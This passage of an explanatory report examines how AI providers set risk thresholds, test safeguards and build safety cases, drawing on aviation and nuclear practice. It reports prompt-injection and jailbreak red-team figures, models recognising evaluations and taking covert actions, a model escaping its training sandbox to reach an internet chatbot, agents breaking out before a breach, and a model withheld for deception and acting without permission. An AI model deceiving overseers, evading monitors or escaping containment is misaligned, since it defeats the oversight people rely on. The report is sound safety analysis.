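OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets a much higher threshold for the scale of harm. It defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An accident that killed 500 people would therefore meet California's definition of catastrophic but not OpenAI's definition of severe. Within that scope, the framework sets two capability thresholds for each category of risk. A model is High if it significantly increases the risk from an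 existing route to severe harm, and Critical if it opens an unprecedented kind of route. In biology, for instance, a High model gives novices "meaningful" help in making a known weapon, compared with the tools available in 2021. A Critical model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new weapon, or can carry out the whole process of creating a known or new threat without human intervention.

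Both levels trigger action, which is a strength. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and for a Critical model it needs them during development too. If it has not yet specified what would be adequate at the Critical level, it must halt development. The weakness is in how OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a level. Automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores that OpenAI fixes in advance, but reaching one only prompts the company's internal Safety Advisory Group to make a "holistic judgment", and OpenAI's leaders can reject the group's recommendations on safeguards. The definitions of the levels also rely heavily on imprecise words such as "meaningful" and "significantly". One criterion for the Critical level in AI research is firmer, requiring a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained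 for several months.

Anthropic's CB-1 and CB-2 are also capability thresholds. CB-1 concerns significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 concerns help for better-resourced groups with new weapons that could do far more damage.

A model that reaches a capability threshold is not necessarily too dangerous to use. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra was the first model it had rated Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI prepared stronger safeguards for the release. In November, it gave GPT-6 Cyber the same rating and offered it to a small group of vetted customers. OpenAI said GPT-6 Cyber had helped develop working exploits for 948 Linux kernel flaws, 588 of them previously unknown, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

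Results like these are conclusive because one success proves that a capability exists. Proving that a capability is absent is much harder, because a more skilled tester might have found it. OpenAI accepts this and treats any one-time test as a lower bound on what a model can do.

The framework leaves room for failure rates. For every safeguard, OpenAI is supposed to choose a measure of effectiveness and an "efficacy threshold" that the safeguard must reach. These thresholds could be the AI equivalent of the aviation figures, but OpenAI sets them for each deployment, and the general framework gives no standard value. It also has no outer limit like the British ones. Its test is whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, which resembles ALARP without the rule about gross disproportion. It even allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model without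 comparable protection, provided OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival, and judges that the overall risk does not meaningfully rise.

The framework may soon change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already revising it in August.

### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a provider wants to fill in one of those blanks. It draws *n* requests at random from the kind its filter will receive, and the filter handles all of them correctly. If the filter's true failure rate is *p*, the probability of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which that probability falls to 5%, because any higher rate would make a result with no failures even less likely. For large *n*, this bound is very close to 3/*n*, a shortcut statisticians call the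 rule of three.

Three thousand tests without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 0.1%. A rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a spelling checker, but an attacker can keep trying to get past the filter. If each independent attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

| Clean tests | 95% upper bound on failure rate | Chance that 1,000 independent attempts succeed at least once, at that bound |
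|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | over 99.9% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 63% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | about 10% |
| 60,000 | 0.005% | about 5% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | about 1% |

To be 95% confident that an attacker has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, a provider needs about 60 tests for every attempt it expects, with no failures. For 1,000 expected attempts, that means 60,000 tests. This is manageable for a chatbot because automated tests are cheap and far easier to repeat than an aircraft manufacturer's test flights.

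The table assumes that the tests are independent, but 3,000 rewordings of 30 basic tricks may give the provider little more information than 30 tests would. It also assumes that the answers are marked correctly. If the marker, which is often another AI model, overlooks one bad answer in 10, the upper bound rises from 3/*n* to about 3.3/*n*, and it rises much further if the marker tends to miss the same bad answers as the filter. A provider that repairs the failures it finds needs fresh tests to measure the new failure rate, because rerunning the old tests shows only that it can repair those failures.

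### Why aviation does not test its way to one in a billion

By the rule of three, an aircraft manufacturer would need 3 billion hours of failure-free running to show with 95% confidence that a system's failure rate is at most one per billion hours. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the system, or about 340 years with 1,000 copies running day and night.

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA, examined the main ways software engineers might establish very low failure rates without impossibly long tests. One was to track how the failure rate falls as programmers fix bugs and extrapolate the curve, but confirming that the curve holds at such low rates also takes impossibly long. Another was to have separate teams write several versions of a program and let the versions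 vote. If two versions each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, they should almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli objected that nobody can test the assumption of independence precisely enough. An experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986 had already produced evidence against it. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of the same program, and the versions failed on the same inputs much more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Two AI filters that learned from similar examples are likely to have the same problem.

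Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. They considered a program that has run for a time *t*₀ without failing. A reasonable person who had no strong opinion beforehand should give it a *t*₀/(*t*₀ + *t*) chance of surviving a further time *t*. After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000. Any much stronger claim must rely on evidence other than the test, and Littlewood and Strigini doubted that the other evidence available could support a claim several orders of magnitude stronger.

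Aviation regulators therefore don't require manufacturers to demonstrate a one-in-a-billion failure rate by testing. For hardware, engineers measure the failure rates of individual parts, which are high enough to observe, and combine them in a model of the aircraft that includes the backups for critical parts. For software, the industry standard prescribes how carefully engineers must work, based on how severe a failure could be, and doesn't assign a failure rate. For the most critical software, engineers must trace every line of code to a requirement and show by testing that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Inspectors check the records, and airlines report what goes wrong in service.

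Engineers have to judge whether these practices achieve a rate of one failure in a billion hours, and aircraft's good service record supports that judgement. An AI provider has less evidence to draw on, because a trained model has no lines of code that can be traced to a requirement. The provider can still make a safety case, but it has to rely more on testing than an aircraft manufacturer does.

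### Attackers choose their inputs

The other difficulty is that the rule of three describes random requests, whereas attackers learn from their failures. Anthropic's November 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4.5 shows how this changes the figures. It reports a test of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads, such as a web page, to make it act against its user. The attack succeeded about 5% of the time with one attempt, about 34% with 10, and 63% with 100.

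If the attempts had been independent, a series of 100 would have included at least one success more than 99% of the time. The actual figure is lower because some scenarios are easy to break and others resist almost every attack, a difference that an average failure rate conceals. A provider that reports only the 5% rate for single attempts greatly understates the risk from an attacker who keeps trying, but calculating that risk from the 5% as if attempts were independent overstates it.

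Anthropic published a larger test in January 2026, in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. The classifiers are filters that check conversations for help with dangerous weapons. Red-teamers, testers paid to behave like attackers, spent about 1,700 hours on the system and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak, which is a single trick that unlocks answers to almost any forbidden question. The filters wrongly refused about 0.05% of harmless requests in ordinary traffic. Any such report should include this rate, because a filter could prevent every safety failure by refusing every request.

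The 1,700 hours of work are more informative than the failure rate of 0.0005% implied by one success in 198,000 attempts, because whoever finds the vulnerability can probably reuse it until Anthropic repairs it. Those hours amount to about a year's work for one person, but a single discovery is weak evidence of how often vulnerabilities can be found. If discoveries arrive at random, the result is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a rate as high as one every 360 hours. At that rate, three skilled people working for a week, or 120 hours in total, would have about a 28% chance of finding one.

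A threshold for deliberate attacks should specify how much effort by an attacker the system must withstand, much as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's design basis threat describes attackers by their equipment and training. Banks similarly choose safes by how long they withstand a burglar with given tools.

### Models may recognise the test

In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect emissions tests and run cleanly only during them. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the permitted nitrogen oxides. Repeating the same laboratory tests would not have exposed this, because the cars would have run cleanly each time.

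AI models can do something similar without anyone programming them to. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025) asked models to distinguish tests from real use in 1,000 prompts and transcripts, and scored their answers on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best of these models, which are now old, was Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a score of 0.83. A human comparison group scored 0.92.

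Apollo Research and OpenAI found in 2025 that models behave differently when they recognise a test, which makes their failure rates harder to measure. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, they trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or hiding information from its user. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, the kind of figure a failure threshold needs. But the models' reasoning often included remarks that they were probably being tested, and the experiments showed that this belief made covert actions rarer. The researchers could not rule out that it accounted for part of the improvement.

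OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, expects models to become more aware of when someone is testing them, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. If a model deliberately underperforms, the Preparedness Framework calls for a testing method that overcomes this or a cautious upper limit on what the model is assumed to be able to do. That is reasonable for capabilities, but a more direct way to assess behaviour is to measure failures in a random sample of the model's ordinary work, where there is no test to recognise. This is slower and finds failures only after they have happened, so it suits minor violations better than catastrophic ones. Recognising tests is also less of a problem with a separate filter that sorts requests into permitted and forbidden than with an agent that plans its own actions.

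### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

In late November 2026 OpenAI suggested a threshold that avoids some of these difficulties because it does not measure behaviour. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed comparing models by how well they predict text. A week later, on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run the company, included this comparison in a plan to limit how much smarter than people AI may become. They published the plan hours after Amodei put forward his own legislative proposals.

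A language model reads text in small pieces called tokens, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over a whole text. A perfect predictor would score 0. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, OpenAI measures log-perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model that began solving open problems in mathematics about 0.76. Assuming natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability of the right token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

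Pachocki argues that new abilities appear with even these small drops in the score, and that nobody can tell in advance which ones. He expects more to appear between 0.70 and 0.68. Developers would agree not to cross a certain score until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* adds that the limits should loosen as safety techniques improve, and that the test for passing the first limit should be monitorability. Monitorability is how reliably a monitor can spot unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions.

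This is a very general capability threshold. The closest equivalent in the older industries is probably the limit on a reactor's heat output. The NRC writes a maximum into each licence, and an operator that wants more power has to redo its safety analysis. Heat output determines how much the safeguards must handle, though it doesn't measure how safe the plant is.

Inspectors can measure a reactor's output, but outsiders cannot check OpenAI's scores because the test text is the company's private code. Infocom reports that TechCrunch made this criticism. Microsoft has come closest to an outside check. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Microsoft ran its MAI-2 Base model on the same text with OpenAI's permission and got 0.819, about the same as the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The scores are comparable because the two companies divide text into tokens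 in the same way. But Microsoft tested its own model, not OpenAI's, and its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, called the arrangement a special case.

This problem looks solvable. An independent body could keep a secret collection of new texts, run every company's models on it, and report the score per byte, so that differences in how models split text into tokens don't affect the comparison. The choice of texts may matter less than expected. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* measured the models underlying 19 openly available reasoning systems on web pages, code and a miscellaneous collection, and the three sets of scores agreed closely. This agreement also weakens an objection from the philosopher Toby Ord, who suspected that OpenAI's curve partly reflects the growing amount of code in its training data.

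A harder problem is that perplexity describes a model as it is after pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which the model learns to predict text. Later training, and letting the model reason at length before it answers, can greatly increase its abilities without improving the score. Pachocki himself lists this among the measure's weaknesses, according to Mint's *Explained*. As thezvi points out, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 are close together on OpenAI's graph, though almost three years of progress separate them. A limit slightly below GPT-4's score would have permitted nearly all of that progress.

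Ivanov tried to estimate this gap. He fitted a line that predicts each system's score on a general index of AI capability from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% (95% interval 35% to 75%) of the 13.3 points a year for the best openly available models. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would. One reason to expect a smaller slowdown is that companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more money into everything else.

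A cap would also give companies near the limit a reason to want bad test scores, when they normally want good ones. Ivanov gives the example of a model that never produces the letter Z. Its perplexity is infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur, yet it could be as capable as any other model. An inspector would catch that trick, but there may be subtler ones.

The proposal is also not yet a working threshold, because it still lacks a first limit, a body to check compliance and a penalty for crossing the line, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) notes. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning, but Reuters found no account of how anyone would measure or verify such a milestone, according to *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits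 Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (IBTimes Australia, 2026). A failure rate would be most useful here. Testers could plant a known number of violations in a model's work and require the monitor to catch, say, 99.9% of them before training continues. Perplexity would then determine when a company has to take the test, which it would pass if the monitor's failure rate was low enough.

### Writing a threshold

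A defensible threshold has to specify the population of cases it covers, how hard the testers try, how confident they must be in the result, and what happens if the system fails. The provider should settle all four before it sees any results. For the photo-editing service with the problem of sexual deepfakes, a threshold might read:

> Before each release, testers draw a sample of 60,000 requests for sexual edits of real people. The requests come from last quarter's blocked traffic and from new rewordings in the service's ten most common languages, and testers pair them with photographs of consenting adults. Three specialists then spend a week trying to get past the filters. If the 95% upper bound on the share of requests the filters miss exceeds 1 in 10,000, or if the specialists find a method that works repeatedly, the editing feature stays off until the service passes a new test.

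With 60,000 requests, this allows one miss but not two, since two misses put the upper bound at 1.05 in 10,000. Even a filter with a true miss rate of one in 60,000 would fail about a quarter of the time by chance. A provider can reduce that risk by testing more requests, which gives it a commercial reason to collect better evidence. The specialists' week of testing covers what the random sample cannot, but it protects only against attackers with roughly their skill and patience.

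Setting the threshold at 1 in 10,000 requires a judgment about how many victims are tolerable, which statistics cannot provide. If a million people try to generate a nude picture of a stranger in the first fortnight, that rate still permits 100 pictures. For help with a biological weapon, one success could be too many, so a provider would do better to base the threshold on how many hours an expert needs to get that help, with a wide margin over the effort it expects from a real attacker.

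## Can a provider show that a model is safe enough?

A test result supports one claim about a model, but the decision to release the model depends on many claims. In older safety-critical industries, a safety case explains why the results together show that a system is safe enough. It has four parts. The claim states what is safe enough. The argument divides that claim into smaller ones that would together establish it. Evidence, such as a test report or an inspection record, supports each smaller claim. The scope sets the conditions under which the case holds, such as the system version and its users.

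### A small example

Engineers often draw the argument as a diagram. The best-known method is Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s. A rectangle holds a claim, called a "goal". A parallelogram holds a "strategy", which explains how a goal divides into smaller ones. A circle holds evidence, called a "solution", and a rounded box holds the context. By 2014 about three quarters of British military aircraft had a safety case in GSN, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

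The imaginary photo-editing service could use GSN for one limited claim about its image model:

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal 1 | When ordinary users ask for a sexual edit of a real person, fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests succeed |
| Context | Image model 4.2 with filter version 17, in the app only, where a picture goes only to the user who asked for it |
| Strategy | Argue that the filters passed a test, that the test resembles real use, and that the app runs the same filters as the test |
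| Goal 2 | The filters miss fewer than 1 in 10,000 requests of the kind in the test |
| Solution 2 | Test report: one miss in 60,000 requests |
| Goal 3 | The test requests resemble those that users send |
| Solution 3 | A comparison of the test requests with last quarter's blocked requests, by language and wording |
| Goal 4 | The app runs the same model and filters as the test |
| Solution 4 | A log of the versions in the app, matched to the test report |

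Goal 1 needs all three of the goals below it. Suppose people complain about pictures of real women in transparent clothes, and staff discover that users have been asking for outfits "made of glass", a phrase the filters never blocked. Solution 3 has failed, because a comparison with blocked requests leaves out every request that got through. The test report and the log are still accurate, but nobody can now tell what one miss in 60,000 means for real users, so Goal 1 is no longer supported. Running the same test again would not help, and the provider instead needs a sample of the requests its filters allowed.

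The safety case can also lapse while all its evidence is still sound. If the company lets the model post its pictures in public threads, the context stated in the case no longer matches the service, and the case needs a new argument.

A diagram like this exposes weak points but doesn't measure them. If each of the three lower goals independently had a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all three were true would be about 86%. With 30 such goals, as in a modest real case, it would be about 21%. Engineers have proposed subtler ways to calculate confidence, but Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA showed in 2017 that these can give implausible results, and in practice reviewers use their judgement.

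### From reactors to the Nimrod

Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965. They spread to offshore oil after the Piper Alpha disaster of 1988, when a crew on the North Sea platform restarted a pump without knowing that its safety valve had been removed for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator write a safety case and submit it to the regulator, mainly so that the operator could satisfy itself that its platform was safe. Regulations of 1992 made this compulsory.

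The best-known failure of a safety case involved a Royal Air Force Nimrod patrol aircraft. In September 2006 it caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air duct. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had finished the aircraft's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team the year before.

Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, reviewed the loss for the government and published his report in 2009. He found that the people responsible had treated the safety case as paperwork and assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for more than 30 years. They rated the fire risk in the relevant part of the aircraft as tolerable, partly because they believed the duct was under pressure only while the engines started, but it could carry hot air for long periods in flight. BAE Systems handed over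 its work with more than 40% of the hazards still open. The independent adviser supported the work without properly reading the reports.

The Nimrod safety case looked like a good one, with listed hazards, ratings and signatures. The people who prepared it could have checked their belief about the duct against how crews used the aircraft, but they had no strong reason to, because they already knew what conclusion they were supposed to reach.

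### Leveson's objection

Nancy Leveson, the engineer behind STPA, thinks the format itself encourages this. In *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), she argued that people who have to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will overlook or explain away evidence that it isn't. Psychologists call this confirmation bias. In a 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule, and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Many guessed that the numbers had to go up by two, and tested only sets that fitted, such as 8, 10, 12. The rule was any three increasing numbers, so trying 1, 2, 3, which their guess ruled out, would have shown them that the guess was wrong.

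Leveson would instead have engineers show how the system could become unsafe. Defenders of safety cases reply that a proper case is based on a hazard analysis, so this work should already have been done. Textbooks do describe the method that way, but the Nimrod safety case also included a hazard analysis, and it was done badly.

Buhl, Sett and colleagues acknowledge in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective. Practitioners are judging their own work, so their opinion is only weak evidence.

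Haddon-Cave's remedy was to rename the documents "risk cases" and keep them short, so that the people writing them would focus on what could go wrong. The Ministry of Defence rejected the idea. A more thorough remedy is eliminative argumentation, which John Goodenough, Charles Weinstock and Ari Klein developed at Carnegie Mellon University. Under every claim, the writer lists reasons why it might be false and has to rule out each one. For Goal 3 of the photo service, one obvious doubt is "the worst requests may be the ones we never blocked". A company can also pay someone to write the case against its own system. These remedies make it harder to leave out doubts that somebody has raised, but the case can still miss problems that nobody thought of.

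### The 2024 proposals

The first detailed proposals for AI used the format from the older industries, but the arguments had to be new. *Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems*, published by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors in March 2024, describes four that a developer could make. The developer could argue that its model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it. Failing that, it could argue that the model would behave well even if it had the chance to cause one, or that trustworthy AI advisers judge it safe. The four are roughly in order of how capable the model is, because the first fails once a model can do serious damage and the second fails once it can get round its safeguards.

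In October, Buhl and colleagues explained what a safety case would add to the capability thresholds that companies had begun to publish. A company's framework sets thresholds for all its models, while a safety case has to explain why staying below them makes a particular model safe enough.

They also sketched an example for a chatbot open to anyone with a free account. The objective was to keep the probability of the chatbot causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in 10 million a year. The evidence would include expert opinions on where to draw the red lines, test results, a report from outside testers, and a forecast of how much users might improve the model after release. The scope allowed for a year of such improvements, after which the developer would have to write a new case.

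They warned that the sketch was only an illustration. Its objective is a probability of disaster of less than one in 10 million a year, but none of the listed evidence measures that probability. A provider would have to rely on judgement alone to infer it from a result such as "our testers could not make it design a weapon".

### The York critique

Shaun Feakins, Ibrahim Habli and Phillip Morgan of the University of York argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that AI researchers adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Both 2024 papers justified using safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in safety-critical industries. Feakins, Habli and Morgan object that this record provides no evidence about AI if researchers don't carry over the techniques.

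The largest omission from most AI safety cases is the model's development. In older industries, a safety case begins with the design and lasts until the system goes out of service. Most AI safety cases begin with a finished model and cover whether it is safe to deploy. Researchers at York object that this means judging a model safe because its developer tested it and found nothing wrong. An aircraft engine is safe to use because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, and testing it against bird strikes is one check among many. For a language model, the equivalent decisions include which texts about weapons to remove from the training data, and whether to adopt a new architecture that makes the model's reasoning harder to read.

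They also find hazard identification weak. Clymer's paper considers only catastrophes, which it defines as thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a developer has accidentally trained a model to pursue the wrong goal. It is unclear whether this becomes a hazard only once the expected damage reaches billions of dollars, and who would decide. An engineer would immediately record the wrong goal as a hazard and then estimate how bad its effects could be.

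Some of the arguments have more basic gaps. In one published template, no argument connects the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" to the evidence for it. Another paper suggests that a company's safety culture matters mainly for less capable systems. Feakins, Habli and Morgan think the opposite is more plausible, because the people running a powerful and opaque system have more ways to cause a disaster.

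Their fix is to base the argument on ordinary risk management. The developer identifies hazards, removes those it can, reduces the others, and keeps a log of what it did. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept the remaining risk. In their example of weapons knowledge, the developer can't remove every relevant text from the training data, so it trains the model on human ratings to refuse dangerous requests. That is unreliable, so it also trains the model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. Training on ratings tends to make a model flatter its users, which a test for dangerous answers alone would not have revealed. The risk owner has to decide whether to accept the flattery in exchange for the refusals.

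They then draw a GSN diagram for the goal that a frontier system "does not lead to catastrophic impact". The diagram divides this goal by hazard: help with weapons of mass destruction, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. The argument for each hazard covers development, deployment and the period after deployment.

The criticism is more convincing than the diagram. The diagram covers two hazards, which the York paper calls two of many, so it can't support a claim about catastrophe in general. Much of its evidence is published research about AI systems in general, so it shows where a developer's own results would go. The paper's answer to extreme risks is also incomplete. It says that even a negligible chance of human extinction would seem to make the risk infinite, and suggests applying the ALARP rule, which requires reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further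 is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. But no finite cost is grossly disproportionate to an infinite benefit, so the rule works only after somebody has put a finite value on the loss.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued in 2025 that safety cases are bad for a company's thinking and that companies should instead publish reports on the risks they found. The York reply is that a proper safety case gathers that evidence throughout development. But Greenblatt's worry is essentially Leveson's, and a longer document doesn't resolve it unless somebody is assigned to look for problems.

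### OpenAI's rules for training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026 partly address the main York complaint, because they apply during reinforcement learning, before a model is finished. The company had already begun to ask for evidence before training further. In August, it kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and collect more evidence of alignment. This evidence supports the large run only if the model behaves the same way at the larger scale.

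The guidelines ask for evidence about alignment, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* gives many of the details:

- Staff and AI agents should clean the training data, and the automated graders that score the model's work should penalise cheating.
- Developers should track whether a model recognises tests, and set levels at which this blocks the run.
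- Intermediate versions of the model should attack the sandbox, the sealed environment in which it trains, so that engineers can close any gaps.
- Monitors should watch the run live, and the developer should store the records where nobody can alter them.

Under OpenAI's guidelines, several senior people should review a training run's safety case, including the head of research or a vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* ("OpenAI proposes safety guidelines for frontier AI training"). Any one of them can veto the run. The research leaders in charge of a run answer for its safety case in their performance reviews. The guidelines come closest to Leveson's remedy in calling for written dissents and "pre-mortems", in which staff imagine that the run has gone wrong and work out why.

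thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the guidelines as miles ahead of current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the decision doesn't rest with one level of management.

*Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that by November, every research job in which a model acts as an agent had to have an approved safety case. The rule is part of Control Room, a system that checks whether a job still has permission before the model produces more output. It guarantees that a safety case exists and that somebody approved it, but the Nimrod also had an approved safety case, so approval alone does not show that a job is safe.

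OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) extends the checks beyond training. A model moves from research to use by OpenAI's employees, and then to release to customers. Each move requires a safety review of both the model and its safeguards. The company considers it responsible to train frontier models only if they have no live internet access, and it has teams of its strongest models look for a way out.

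The post is less definite about who decides. The company's Safety Advisory Group "may" review the decisions, and the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. OpenAI made that committee an independent oversight body of the board in 2024, but the committee is still part of OpenAI, and nobody outside the company has to approve the decisions.

OpenAI wants the rest of the industry to accept a similar duty. Its plan of 30 November would require companies to prove that their safeguards are adequate before a model passes an agreed capability limit. The plan does not specify what role governments would have, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) ("OpenAI proposes limits and safeguards for superintelligence").

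A review can now stop a run, and there is a technical means of enforcing it. Matching the rigour of aviation is still a goal, and OpenAI is still writing the framework that is meant to turn the guidelines into rules. The people with vetoes decide what would make an argument good enough.

### One support that failed

An incident on 20 September shows how such an argument can fail. In August OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause the activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). This expectation applied to reinforcement learning with tools for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, so it probably covered the run involved.

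During that run, a model used a network misconfiguration to reach a chatbot on the internet. BusinessToday's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began to look at it three minutes later, so that part of the argument was correct. But the run did not stop automatically, as staff had expected it to, and they were unsure whether it should have. Somebody shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work*.

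A claim such as "staff will stop a dangerous run within half an hour" needs evidence that the monitor detects the problem, that people decide to act, and that the stop works. In the September run, the monitoring was sound, but the decision and the stop were not. OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* ("OpenAI discloses a loss of control over a model"). A week after the incident, the new guidelines called for an automatic pause if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Read literally, that rule would not have stopped the September run, because a reviewer had acknowledged the alert. Control Room repairs the stop, but a person or a monitor still has to decide to use it.

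### Which claims can a provider support now?

The strongest claims a provider can make are about ordinary engineering. OpenAI says that Control Room cuts off a job's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. Engineers can test that thousands of times, under heavy load and with parts of the system switched off, and an inspector could watch. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that OpenAI has not published independent test results or figures on how often it has used the system, though it could publish both.

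A provider can also support a claim about a filter if it states which requests it tested, with how much effort, and over what period. Claims that a model lacks some ability are reasonable for weak models but become harder to defend as models improve. OpenAI can no longer make such a claim about Astra and cyberattacks because it has rated the model Critical.

Claims about monitoring are harder to support because the evidence is so specific. BusinessToday reports that OpenAI replayed the records of July's Hugging Face attack through its new monitors, which raised the alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their sandbox and more than 30 hours before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that OpenAI would catch the same attack again, but weaker evidence about the next attack, since the engineers knew what they were looking for and the recorded agents could not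 react to the new monitors.

Containment is similarly difficult to demonstrate. If OpenAI's strongest models attack a sandbox for weeks without escaping, that is evidence that it can contain models of roughly their ability. But a training run is meant to produce a stronger model. Letting intermediate versions attack the sandbox narrows this gap, though each result becomes slightly out of date once training resumes.

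No provider can yet show that a model will behave well wherever people use it. Tests can refute such a claim, as they did for GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI decided not to release that model because it was more deceptive than its predecessor and went ahead with tasks without asking permission. thezvi quotes the company's head of safety systems on both points. But a model that passes may have recognised the test, or may later meet a situation that nobody tested. A claim about the yearly probability of a catastrophe is even harder to establish, because it requires both the good-behaviour claim and a complete list of hazards.

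OpenAI accepts that it can't yet fully rely on alignment, so it depends on sandboxes and monitoring during training. After training, employees can connect a model to the internet and to the company's messages and code. A sandbox would defeat the purpose of that access, so alignment matters more at the same time as mistakes can do more harm. A provider that can't support the claim about alignment can still make a narrower safety case by giving the model fewer permissions and requiring a person to approve irreversible actions. Its case would then depend mainly on controls that engineers know how to test.

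## How should changes to models and safeguards be recorded and approved?

The photo-editing service's safety case covers image model 4.2 and filter version 17, so it no longer applies once an engineer installs filter version 18. Older industries handle this with configuration management. They keep an exact record of what a system consists of and control who may change it.

The company starts with a baseline, a complete description of the system as its reviewers approved it. For the photo service, the baseline covers the model, both filters and their settings, and every place where the tool appears. The company records each later change with the date, the reason, the test results, and the names of the people who made and approved it.

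The record also links every safeguard to the hazard it is meant to reduce. Suppose the service limits users to 20 edits an hour to slow down people who try one wording after another to get past the filters. A product manager who knows only that customers dislike the limit might raise it to 500. If she can read the limit's purpose in the record, she knows what protection she would weaken by raising it.

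An AI provider needs a rule for which changes require approval. Requiring approval for every change slows work severely and leads staff to bypass the process, but requiring it for too few can let a dangerous change through as routine.

### Where four industries draw the line

American aviation rules divide design changes into minor and major. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Changes to Type Certificates*, a minor change has no appreciable effect on an aircraft's weight, balance, strength, reliability, operation or anything else that bears on its airworthiness. All other changes are major. Manufacturers classify their own changes, and the FAA lets some of them approve minor ones before sending the agency any data.

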